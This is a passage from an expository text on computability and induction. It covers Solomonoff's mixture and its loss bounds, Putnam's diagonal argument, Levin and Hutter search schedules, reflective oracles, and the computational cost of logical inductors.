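After four bits, C has 8/9 of the total, so the mixture mostly follows C.

### A loss bound in bits

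No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-\ell_i}\,\mu_i(x).$$

This one line proves that the mixture dominates every predictor on the list. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns it into a bound on total logarithmic loss, measured in bits:

$$L_\xi \le L_i + \ell_i.$$

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds any listed predictor's by at most the length of that predictor's program, however long the sequence is. In the example, C loses nothing and its program is 2 bits long, so the mixture can lose at most 2 bits. It loses $\log_2(32/9)$, or about 1.83 bits.

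The bound also limits the mixture's total error. If the mixture gives the correct bit a probability $p$, its error $1-p$ is at most $\ln(1/p)$. On a sequence that a $k$-bit program predicts with certainty, the errors therefore add up to at most $k \ln 2$. The four errors in the example add up to about 1.02, below the limit of 1.39.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether this result supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The proof needs only positive weights with a finite sum, so many other weights would work. Program length also depends on the programming language. Switching between two given languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large.

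### Why the mixture needs no budgets

We can read the table as a set of accounts. Every program starts with 1 dollar before weighting, so program C, whose weight is 1/4, starts with 25 cents. Its capital at any time is its weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the bits so far. Each new bit multiplies a program's capital by a number between 0 and 1, so the capital never falls below zero. A program gains influence by losing capital more slowly than the others.

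Program B assigned probability 1 to the second bit being 1, but the bit was 0, so B's logarithmic loss is infinite. The mixture loses only B's 25 cents. A trader's losses have no such limit, so the supertrader needs budgeted copies of each trader, while the mixture needs only one copy of each predictor.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Ideally, the list would contain every computable predictor and the mixture would be computable. In a 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's work on a formal logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no method can achieve both.

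Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 before each bit, then output a bit to which the predictor gives at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable. The predictor has a logarithmic loss of at least 1 bit at every step, while a predictor that runs this program has zero loss.

The three-program mixture assigns a probability of 75% to the first bit being 1, so we choose 0. This reduces the weights of B and C to zero and leaves only the fair coin, which assigns 50% to each value of every later bit. We can keep choosing 0, and after $n$ zeros the mixture has lost $n+1$ bits, while a program that always predicts 0 has lost none.

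Adding that program to the list would only change the sequence we choose. If a mixture of all computable predictors were computable, the program for its diagonal sequence would be on the list with some length $\ell$. The mixture's loss on that sequence could then never exceed $\ell$ bits, but it would be at least $n$ bits after $n$ rounds. These bounds contradict each other once $n > \ell$, so no such mixture is computable.

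### Approximating the mixture from below

Solomonoff considered this mixture and noted that it was not computable. He also proposed others, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous in a form that allows programs to stop predicting. In this form, $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits produces output beginning with $x$. Some runs print $x$ and then nothing more, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure.

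A program can list all the semimeasures of this kind because it doesn't need to check which programs keep printing. $M$ is one of these semimeasures and dominates all of them.

We can approximate $M(x)$ by running the computer on more and more inputs for longer and longer. If inputs with a total probability of 0.20 have made it print $x$ so far, then $M(x)$ is at least 0.20. Later runs can only raise this figure, but no program can always compute by how much.

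Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios. Suppose our estimates are 0.10 for $M(x1)$ and 0.20 for $M(x)$, which gives a 50% chance that the next bit is 1. If more computing raises the estimates to 0.12 and 0.30, the prediction falls to 40%. The estimated predictions converge, but Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) point out in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that, for quantities of this kind, we don't know at any finite stage how close the estimate is or whether it is too high or too low.

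Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to show that no program can approximate the mixture's predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 50%, then writing a 0 and starting again. The bound would always pass 50% eventually, because the mixture learns any sequence that is all 1s from some point on. The sequence would therefore be computable and contain infinitely many 0s, each of which the mixture gave a probability below 50%. This is impossible, because the mixture learns every computable sequence.

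### Clocks and their price

To make the mixture computable, we can pair every program with a polynomial time limit, as we did for the efficient traders, and have it predict 50% for any bit on which it runs out of time. Every entry on the resulting list then gives a prediction for every bit, and the list includes every polynomial-time predictor. A computer can calculate the mixture to any accuracy because entries far down the list have a tiny total weight.

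However, the mixture is no longer in the class of programs it covers. Its diagonal sequence is computable, but no polynomial-time program can predict that sequence with certainty. If one could, the mixture's loss on the sequence would be bounded, but it grows without limit. A logical inductor is also outside the class of traders it guards against, since it takes longer to run than they do.

More powerful computers do not remove the problem. Even if the predictors could use a device that solves the halting problem, a diagonal argument would show that their mixture is outside the class.

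### Patterns that fix only some bits

Solomonoff's mixture combines predictors that must each predict the whole sequence, whereas a trader in logical induction can bet on a single pattern and ignore everything else.

Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. A simple program can give each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1, then predict with certainty that the next bit will match it. This program loses 1 bit per pair, so the mixture loses at most 1 bit per pair plus the program's length. This bound limits only the total loss, so if the mixture predicts the odd bits better than chance, it can do worse on the even bits and still satisfy the bound.

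Marcus Hutter asked whether the mixture quickly learns the bits that such a pattern fixes. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found in 2011 that the answer depends on how we treat the probability lost when $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. Dividing $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$ can leave large errors on the even bits forever. Dividing by $M(x0)+M(x1)$ instead makes the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this normalized mixture. It still dominates $M$, and its probabilities for the correct values of the bits that the pattern fixes tend to 1.

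The 2011 proof of convergence relied on an unpublished result and gave no rate. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove convergence and give rates. The table lists their bounds and the standard bound for whole sequences. $k$ is the length of the program for the sequence, pattern or rule, and the middle three rows omit constant factors.

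| What the mixture predicts | What we add up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a computable sequence | Errors | $k\ln 2$ plus a constant |
| Bits fixed by a pattern | Squared errors | $k^4\,4^k$ |
| Bits fixed by a pattern, up to bit $N$ | Errors | $k^2\,2^k(\log N)^2(\log\log N)^2$ |
| Labels from a rule with a fixed time limit | Squared errors | $k^3(\log k)^4$ |
| The same labels, using programs that predict only labels | Errors | $k\ln 2$ plus a constant |

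For repeated bits, the sum of the errors can grow without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that on some sequences it reaches at least the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ for infinitely many $N$. On these sequences, the mixture becomes ever more certain that the next even bit will follow the rule, but if it learns the odd bits one at a time, it gives zero probability to the rule holding forever. Such sequences are rare, since any computable random process produces one with probability zero.

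The proof uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice places weights that add up to at most 1 on strings of bits. Bob sends one unit of probability down the tree of strings, dividing it at each branch. Both can only increase their numbers, as in an approximation from below. Alice wins if the ratios of her weights to Bob's probabilities add up to more than 1 along some path.

Bob could always prevent this if he knew her weights in advance. But suppose Alice starts by placing 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. Bob must then send at least 1/2 to 0.

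- If he sends more than 1/2, Alice places 1/2 on the string 1, where Bob has less than 1/2 left.
- If he sends exactly 1/2, all of it must continue to 00. Alice then places 1/2 on 01, and the ratios along that path add up to at least $1/4 + 1 = 5/4$.

On longer strings, Alice can make the sum as large as she likes. Bob's numbers represent the approximations to $M$, which has to commit probability before all the programs have printed their output.

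The factor of $2^k$ in the pattern bounds arises for the same reason as the caps on traders' profits. The proof compares $M$ with a rival predictor built for the pattern. The rival's weight is about $2^{-k}$, and the bound is multiplied by the inverse of this weight instead of depending on its logarithm. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible for general patterns.

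They do prove one for labels. A learner might see film files and have to say whether each film is in color. The rule may be simple even though no short program could generate the films, so a bound that depends on a program for the whole sequence is of little use. The bound in the fourth row of the table depends only on the rule. The last row shows that combining programs that take the films as given and predict only the labels is better still.

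### Mixtures that contain themselves

Hedge handles experts that abstain by treating them as if they copied the mixture's predictions. For example, a predictor with a pattern for only the even bits would use the mixture's probabilities on the odd bits. It and the mixture would then have equal losses on every odd bit, so the loss bound would apply to the even bits alone. This method doesn't work for Solomonoff's mixture, because the copying predictor would have to be on the list, and the mixture's predictions are too hard to compute for that.

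*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) solves this with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device themselves. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than $p$?" The device must answer correctly, except that it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. If a program has some probability of printing nothing, the device also determines how to divide that probability between 0 and 1.

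The diagonal argument fails because of this randomness. Suppose a program queries the device about whether the program itself is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer is correct. But if the device answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 50%, so the device's behavior is consistent. A logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents on a similar paradox.

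With such a device, one predictor dominates a class that includes the predictor itself and any predictors that copy it. Its total logarithmic loss on the bits fixed by a pattern is therefore at most the length of the pattern's program plus a constant. For repeated bits, this means the errors have a finite sum, which the ordinary mixture cannot guarantee. No computer can implement the device exactly, but a program can approximate one in the limit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of device for agents that predict one another and themselves.

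Traders can copy the market without any such device because their strategies can refer to the day's prices. A trader can accept the market's price wherever its own pattern doesn't improve on it.

Kusum also compares how well the two methods' probabilities match observed frequencies. The reflective predictor's average error tends to zero on every sequence, even if we count only forecasts in a chosen range. For a logical inductor, the corresponding theorem guarantees that the average error tends to zero if answers arrive soon enough. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the average repeatedly returns close to zero. Sequence prediction avoids the problem of late answers because each bit arrives before the next forecast.

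### How a logical inductor compares with the mixture

A logical inductor can also predict sequences. Add symbols $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$ to its language, each of which can be true or false, and let the axioms say nothing about them. The price of the sentence "$b_1$ is true, $b_2$ is false, $b_3$ is true" is then a probability for the bits 101. Let $P_\infty(x)$ be the price of the sentence for $x$ in the limit of infinitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that for some positive constant $C$ and every finite sequence $x$,

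$$P_\infty(x) \ge C\,M(x).$$

The limiting prices therefore dominate Solomonoff's mixture $M$. Their total loss is at most $\log_2(1/C)$ bits more than that of $M$, so they also lose little more than any computable predictor.

The proof uses a series of traders, each with 1 dollar to spend. Trader $k$ buys the sentence for $x$ when its price is below $1/(2(k+1))$ of the current lower estimate of $M(x)$. Each dollar it spends buys shares worth at least $2(k+1)$ dollars on average over sequences weighted by $M$. If no constant $C$ worked, then for every $k$, trader $k$ would find enough underpriced sentences to be at least $k$ dollars ahead in some plausible world. A weighted sum of these traders would then exploit the market. The traders don't need the exact value of $M(x)$, because a lower estimate is enough to show that a price is too low.

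The reverse inequality fails. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences in which bit $i$ is 1 if arithmetic proves sentence $i$, 0 if arithmetic refutes it, and either value if it does neither. $M$ gives this set probability zero, because otherwise a program could use $M$ to compute one of the sequences, and no program can do that.

The limiting prices are also harder to compute than $M$. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can approximate from below a probability function that gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and whose probabilities add up correctly. Such a program would also provide upper bounds, since a lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives an upper bound on that of φ. It could then accept each sentence or its negation in turn, keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. This would produce a complete and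 consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, which no program can do, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

A logical inductor's price on any given day is computable, but no program can always calculate how many days the price will take to come within a cent of its limit.

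## Levin's search over all programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin used a list of all programs to solve problems instead of predicting sequences. His method, universal search, takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem, even if nobody knows which program that is.

### Sharing the computing time

Universal search works for problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number can take a very long time, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

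*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces the idea with two programs. If we don't know which one solves a problem faster, we can run both, giving each half of the steps, and stop when one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

Levin search likewise divides its time among all programs. A program $p$ of $l(p)$ bits gets a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the steps. As in Solomonoff's mixture, no program's code is the beginning of another's, so the fractions add up to at most 1. Computer scientists call this way of sharing time dovetailing. A program that runs forever uses only its own share, so it never keeps the others from running. The search checks each answer a program outputs and stops at the first correct one.

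Suppose that $p$ needs $t$ steps to produce a correct answer, including the time to check it. After $T$ steps of the whole search, $p$ has had $2^{-l(p)}\,T$ steps. The search therefore ends by the time

$$T = 2^{l(p)}\,t,$$

and it may end earlier if another program succeeds first.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest $l(p) + \log_2 t$ gives the tightest bound. Adding one bit to a program's length raises the bound as much as doubling its running time. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 10-bit program that needs a million both give a bound of about a billion steps.

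The factor $2^{l(p)}$ does not depend on the size of the problem. This matters for NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Chedid (2017) notes in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* that Levin search would solve them in polynomial time if P = NP. It would do so even if nobody had found a fast program, but it would run forever on a problem with no solution.

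But a constant factor can make a method useless. The table shows how long the search could take if the right program needs only a microsecond.

| Length of the right program | Factor | Limit on search time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 37,000 years |
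| 80 bits | about $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 38 billion years |

Thirty-eight billion years is almost three times the age of the universe.

### Two schedules

A computer with one processor has to run the programs in some order. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) compares two schedules from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi.

The first, SIMPLE, numbers the programs and runs program 1 on every second step. Program 2 gets every second step that remains, program 3 gets every second step that remains after that, and so on. The order is

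$$1\,2\,1\,3\,1\,2\,1\,4\,1\,2\,1\,3\,1\,2\,1\,5\ldots$$

Program $k$ first runs at step $2^{k-1}$ and then once every $2^k$ steps. If program 4 needs 100 steps, it finishes at step $8 + 99 \times 16 = 1{,}592$.

SIMPLE halves a program's share with each place down the list, whereas Levin's rule halves it with each additional bit of the program's length. The difference is large because the number of programs can double with each bit. A 10-bit program might be number 1,000 on the list. SIMPLE would then run it once every $2^{1000}$ steps, compared with once every 1,024 steps under Levin's rule.

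The second schedule, SEARCH, comes much closer to Levin's rule by working in phases. In phase $i$ it runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits from the beginning for at most $2^{\,i-l(p)}$ steps. The whole phase takes at most $2^i$ steps.

Suppose a 10-bit program needs 100 steps, including the check. It gets 64 steps in phase 16, which is too few, and 128 in phase 17. The phases up to the 17th take at most

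$$2 + 4 + 8 + \cdots + 2^{17} = 262{,}142$$

steps. Perfect time-sharing would need 102,400.

The overhead of dovetailing in phases is always less than a factor of 4. A program's last allowance may be almost twice what it needs, and repeating the earlier phases at most doubles the total again. (Chedid's proof gives an overhead of only 2, because it assumes that the program uses up its last allowance exactly.)

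SIMPLE is at most $2^s$ times slower than SEARCH, whatever the problem and whichever program solves it. Hutter points out that SEARCH is itself a program, so it is on SIMPLE's list. If it is program number $s$, SIMPLE runs one step of it every $2^s$ steps. SEARCH looks far better than SIMPLE despite this bound, and Li and Vitányi suggested that it is.

This constant is enormous. If the code for SEARCH is 100 bits long and the list is ordered by length, $s$ is at least $2^{100}$, so $2^s$ has more than $10^{29}$ digits. Hutter therefore recommends SEARCH in practice.

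### Replacing the large factor with five

Levin search is a poor choice when checking an answer is slow, as in Hutter's example of multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. As far as he knew, checking a proposed product took at least on the order of $n^{2.81}$ steps, the same as computing the product with a known fast method. Levin search would have to repeat this check for a huge number of wrong answers.

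Hutter's own algorithm looks for proofs about programs, so it does not need to check answers. It starts from a program $p^*$ that solves the problem, perhaps slowly, and divides the computing time among three processes.

1. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the same result as $p^*$ and never takes more than $t_p(x)$ steps on an input $x$. It adds each such program and its time bound to a list.
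2. The second also gets 10%. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the input at hand, sharing its time among them as Levin search does, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
3. The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest known bound. It stops after 1 step, then starts again with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, each time using the best program found by then.

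For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{(time to calculate } t_p(x)) + c_p .$$

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Once it has a program with a bound of $t_p(x)$, its longest run takes at most $2t_p(x)$ steps, because the limits double. All its runs together take at most $4t_p(x)$ steps, and since it gets only 80% of the time, the whole algorithm takes $5t_p(x)$.

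On large inputs the first term dominates if the time bound is quick to calculate. If a matrix program exists that provably needs at most a constant times $n^2\log n$ steps, Hutter's algorithm would take about five times that bound on large matrices, even if nobody ever wrote the program.

The exponential factors have moved into the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$:

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\,L+1}\cdot O(L^2),$$

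where $l(t_p)$ is the length of the program that calculates the time bound and $L$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, $c_p$ is more than $10^{302}$ steps. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would need over $10^{284}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old.

A user who solves many problems of the same kind spends this time only once. Hutter (2000) notes in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* that the proofs do not depend on the input, so the first process can continue where it left off.

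Chedid proposes a variant with a claimed running time of at most $O(L^2)\,t_p(x)$ and no additive constant, but his proof assumes that the search finishes within its first $t_p(x)$ steps. With a time limit of $T$, the variant writes out only $T\cdot 2^{-L}$ characters of an $L$-bit proof, so it can't finish writing the proof until $T$ reaches $L\cdot 2^L$. On small inputs it therefore has to wait, as Hutter's algorithm does.

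The need for proofs also excludes a fast, correct program unless the formal system can prove that it is correct on every input and prove a time bound. If the only available bound is the program's actual running time, calculating the bound takes as long as running the program, and the large factor $d_p$ applies again.

No such algorithm could exist without some restriction of this kind. Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every program that solves the problem can be replaced by a much faster one, so these problems have no fastest program.

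### Learning which programs to try first

The shares of time can be any positive numbers that add up to at most 1, whether or not they depend on program length. If program $A$ gets a share $m(A)$, the search takes at most about $1/m(A)$ times as long as $A$ does. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) proves a general form of this result, with another constant for the overhead of simulating $A$. Raising the right program's share from one in a billion to one in a million therefore cuts the limit on search time by a factor of 1,000.

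Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a machine could learn better shares from the problems it has already solved. Suppose many successful programs contain the same 200-bit routine. If the machine gives the routine a 20-bit name, every program that uses it once becomes 180 bits shorter, and the limit on the time to find that program falls by a factor of $2^{180}$. Schmidhuber built on this idea in his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which works through a series of tasks and reuses its earlier solutions.

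Achille and Soatto also find a limit on such learning. Suppose the old and new problems are independent draws from the same random process, and the shortest program that describes the process is $K$ bits long. The old problems can then speed up the search by a factor of at most about $2^K$, however many there are. So if the process is simple, the old problems can help only a little. Achille and Soatto argue that human writing is different because it keeps referring to new facts, so the possible speed-up keeps growing with the length of the solution.

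They apply the theory to language models by replacing the program with a written chain of reasoning. Ten bits of relevant information in a prompt can make the right chain 1,024 times as likely, which shortens the search by the same factor.

If we pick programs at random and run each one to the end, the average running time is infinite, even with good shares and even if every program eventually halts. Some programs have a probability of one in a thousand and run for 1,000 steps, others have a probability of one in a million and run for a million steps, and so on. Each of these programs adds 1 step to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. Dovetailing avoids this problem because it never waits for one program to finish.

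### How much searching is unavoidable

Levin's bound is an upper limit on the search time. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) proves lower limits for finding a program that generates a given sequence. These limits apply to methods, including Levin search, that receive only a score for each program they try, such as the number of terms it gets right.

In one of Silva's examples, a program has $k$ unknown settings, each with two options that matter. It scores zero unless every setting is right, so the score can't distinguish a partly correct program from a completely wrong one. For a random target, any search that uses only the score needs at least $(2^k+1)/2$ attempts on average, or about 524,000 for 20 settings. But all the settings can be calculated from the first term of the sequence, with a few arithmetic operations per setting.

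Silva also measures how much searching such knowledge can replace. Let $K(s)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence $s$, which has $N$ terms. If a search can choose among 54 operations for each place in the program, then

$$\text{bits of built-in knowledge} + \log_2(\text{programs tried}) \;\ge\; 0.995\,K(s) - O(\log N)$$

in the worst case. Each bit of knowledge therefore saves at most one bit of searching, which halves the number of attempts. With no such knowledge and a large set of operations, the limit approaches $2^{K(s)}$ attempts, which matches Levin's factor for the shortest program.

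The proof needs strong conditions, such as a score that shows only whether a program reproduces the whole sequence and a search space in which exactly one program does.

Silva's own system uses a lot of built-in knowledge. In under ten minutes it found a 74.5-bit program for a chaotic sequence produced by Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Levin's factor for a program of that length is about $2.7\times10^{22}$. Rule 30 was one of the 14 targets that Silva used while developing the system, so this success is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar sequences.

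### Sharing time and sharing money

The supertrader divides money among programs the way SIMPLE divides computing time, giving the $k$th program on its list a share of $2^{-k}$. This share is the combined weight of trader $k$'s budgeted copies.

If trader 100's clock allows it $n^2+50$ steps on day $n$, it can use 10,050 steps on day 100. If it got only $2^{-100}$ of the computing time, a program that used all those steps would finish after about $1.3\times10^{34}$ steps in total. The supertrader instead runs the program for up to 10,050 steps and then scales down its trades by the exponential factor, which reduces the trader's influence on prices but not its computing time.

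Levin search can leave programs unfinished because it needs only one to succeed. The supertrader can't share time this way, because it has to add up the orders of all the admitted traders before the market can set the day's prices. One program that never finished would stop the market, so every trader needs a time limit.

Levin search can also check whether an answer is correct. But no single day can show that a trader exploits the market, so the supertrader never stops or settles on one trader.

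Mistakes also do less harm in Levin search. A wrong answer wastes only the time needed to produce and check it, and the search then discards it. The supertrader has to make a bad trader's trades along with all the others, so it needs budgets to limit traders' losses as well as limits on their running time.

Hutter's defence of SIMPLE does not directly apply to the supertrader's weights. SIMPLE's list contains every program, including SEARCH, but the supertrader's list contains only efficient traders, and the supertrader is too slow to be one of them.

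## What enumeration adds to the running time

A logical inductor goes through an endless list of programs, but most of its running time comes from checking which worlds are plausible and searching for prices. Both tasks can take exponential time even with a single trader. Levin's search, by contrast, is slow because it divides its steps among all programs.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and the order in which it tries rational prices. We can still estimate how long each part of a day's computation takes.

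The example is a small market on day 3, with three traders, ten atomic sentences and prices in whole cents. The deductive process has not output anything yet. Each program may run for $n^2+50$ steps on day $n$, which is 59 steps on day 3. No trader can have traded more than three shares so far, so only budgets up to 4 dollars need separate copies. The last two columns show the effect of adding a trader or a sentence.

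| Part of the work | 3 traders, 10 sentences | 4 traders, 10 sentences | 3 traders, 11 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to run the programs | 177 | 236 | 177 |
| Terms in the supertrader's sum | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Fractions in Budgeter's formulas | 12,288 | 16,384 | 24,576 |
| Lists of prices to try | $1.1\times10^{20}$ | $1.1\times10^{20}$ | $1.1\times10^{22}$ |

### Running the programs

On day $n$, the market runs the first $n$ programs on the list to get that day's strategies. It can store the strategies from earlier days, and it doesn't need any from before a trader's start day. If every clock allows $n^2+50$ steps, the programs take at most $n(n^2+50)$ steps in total, or about a million on day 100. With any fixed polynomial limit, the total is polynomial in $n$.

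The full list must include clocks for every polynomial, and some large ones may come early. If one of the first thousand programs had a clock of $n^{63}$ steps, it alone could run for $10^{189}$ steps on day 1,000.

A slower timetable solves this. Suppose a program with a clock of $n^j+j$ steps may not start before day $2^{2^j}$. An exponent of 4 is then allowed from day 65,536 and an exponent of 5 from about day 4.3 billion. The largest exponent in use on day $n$ is at most $\log_2\log_2 n$, so $n$ programs take on the order of

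$$n^{\,1+\log_2\log_2 n}$$

steps. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but only just, and a slower timetable would bring it even closer to polynomial time. The supertrader still works, because every trader starts eventually.

### Copies for huge budgets

The supertrader needs a separate copy of each trader for every budget the trader could use up. A short strategy can make this number enormous, because it may define a value once and then use it repeatedly. For example, it can define

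$$y_0 = 2,\quad y_1 = y_0\cdot y_0,\quad y_2 = y_1\cdot y_1,\quad \ldots,\quad y_{10} = y_9\cdot y_9$$

and buy $y_{10}$ shares. Each line squares the previous value, so $y_{10} = 2^{1024}$, or about $1.8\times10^{308}$. The program that bounds the possible losses multiplies the bounds in the same way. With a budget for every whole number of dollars, the supertrader would need more than $10^{308}$ copies of this one trader.

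Doubling the budgets, as before, reduces the number of copies to about a thousand. If each budget is instead the square of the previous one (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), about a dozen are enough. We can give the copy with budget $b$ the trader's weight times $(b^{-2}-b^{-4})$. The factors for all budgets above $b$ then add up to $b^{-4}$, and the supertrader's possible losses stay below 1 dollar.

The length of the numbers remains a problem. After 40 squarings, the value has more than a trillion binary digits. Limiting the size of orders would not help, because squaring a price of 0.9 that many times gives a tiny number with more than a trillion decimal places. The definition of an efficient trader limits the time to write the formula, but not the time to evaluate it. A narrower definition could limit both.

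### Checking plausible worlds

The ten sentences have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of truth values, all of them plausible in the small case. Budgeter's formula contains one fraction for each combination. Twelve copies have budgets small enough to need the formula, so there are 12,288 fractions in total. Each additional unsettled sentence doubles this number.

Budgeter's task is hard even for one trader with one trade. Suppose the deductive process has output nothing about the atoms in a long formula φ, and a trader with a budget of 1 dollar tries to sell two shares of φ at 40 cents each.

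- If some combination of truth values makes φ true, the sale could lose 1.20 dollars, so Budgeter reduces it to 5/3 shares.
- If no combination makes φ true, the sale cannot lose money, so Budgeter leaves it at two shares.

Budgeter's answer therefore shows whether φ is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can do exactly what Budgeter does, however few traders there are.

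Running the deductive process also takes time. If it checks all possible proofs of up to $n$ characters by day $n$, then with an alphabet of 50 characters it must check about $10^{17}$ strings of ten characters by day 10. A process that revealed the same theorems later would take less time per day, and the criterion allows this because it requires only that the process be computable.

### Searching for prices

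A price in whole cents from 0 cents to 1 dollar can take 101 values, so there are $101^{10}$ possible lists of prices for ten sentences, or about $1.1\times10^{20}$. For each list, the market has to evaluate the supertrader's formula, including Budgeter's 12,288 fractions. Trying every list would mean evaluating about $1.4\times10^{24}$ fractions, which would take about 16 days on a computer that evaluated $10^{18}$ of them a second.

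MarketMaker must also find the most the supertrader could gain in any world, but it only has to check one world instead of all 1,024. MarketMaker doesn't use proofs or logic to rule out worlds, so the supertrader always gains the most in the world where everything it bought is true and everything it sold is false.

A grid of whole cents soon becomes too coarse. Suppose the order for each sentence depends only on that sentence's price and changes by one share per dollar. If neighboring prices on the grid are $\delta$ dollars apart, some list has every price within $\delta/2$ of its exact value, and at those prices the ten orders together can gain at most $5\delta$ dollars. On day 3 the limit is 12.5 cents, so steps of 2.5 cents are small enough. On day 20 the limit is about a millionth of a dollar, which requires more than 5 million possible prices per sentence and more than $10^{67}$ lists.

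In this simple case, the market could find each price separately by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. But orders usually depend on several prices at once, and nobody knows an equally fast method that works in general.

The running time also depends on the order in which the search tries prices. In the earlier example with a demand of $3(0.7-p)$, prices from about 66.9 to 71.5 cents are acceptable on day 5. If the search starts with 0 and 1 and then tries fractions in order of increasing denominator, it finds an acceptable price, 5/7, on its 18th attempt. If it starts with a million fractions below 1/2, it makes a million failed attempts before it can find one.

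Combining traders makes the search harder. Suppose there are five traders, each dealing in its own two sentences, with prices in whole cents. In five separate markets, the search would cover $101^2 = 10{,}201$ price lists per market, or 51,005 in total. In one market with all ten sentences, it would cover $1.1\times10^{20}$. However, a single trader can cause the same problem. A program that runs for 10,050 steps on day 100 can name 300 short sentences, which have more than $10^{601}$ possible price lists.

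### A learner that only runs a list

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that also uses an infinite list of programs but needs neither plausible worlds nor a price search. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each program, called a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

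The agent holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance over time, so one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again.

The cost of a round is mainly the cost of running the hypotheses that have joined so far. Suppose each hypothesis takes at most a constant times $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, with a different constant for each one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can cover the whole list in time of order $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ is a factor that tends to infinity as slowly as we like. (It must be computable within the same time limit.)

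For example, if hypothesis $i$ joins in round $2^i$, only 19 hypotheses have joined by round 1,000,000. If each takes at most $5g(t)$ steps, running them all takes at most $95g(t)$ steps. The agent then only has to find the largest of 19 bids.

This is good evidence that an infinite list need not add much running time. But the agent has an easier task than a logical inductor, because it learns each reward before the next round and does not have to give consistent probabilities to related statements. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also guarantee this consistency.

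### Handing the hard steps to an oracle

Oracle induction keeps the traders, budgets and plausible worlds of logical induction, but uses an oracle for the hardest steps. The oracle is a version of the imaginary device used earlier for Solomonoff's mixture, except that its answers are reliable only for programs that run within a time limit.

The algorithm picks one trader's code and budget at random instead of adding up all the traders. The chosen trader specifies a logical condition, and the algorithm outputs a random world that meets it. The market's probability for a statement is the chance that the algorithm outputs a world where the statement is true.

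The oracle helps with three tasks.

- **Satisfiability.** If any combination of ten truth values meets a condition, a random combination meets it with a probability of at least 1/1,024. The algorithm asks whether this probability is above 1/2,048, so one question replaces 1,024 checks.
- **Budgets.** A short program picks a past day and a world at random and checks whether the trader was over budget there. The algorithm asks whether this check can ever find a problem.
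- **Prices.** To pick a world that meets the trader's condition, the algorithm needs its own probabilities, so it asks the oracle about itself. The oracle's answers have to be consistent with what the algorithm then does, and this replaces the search for prices.

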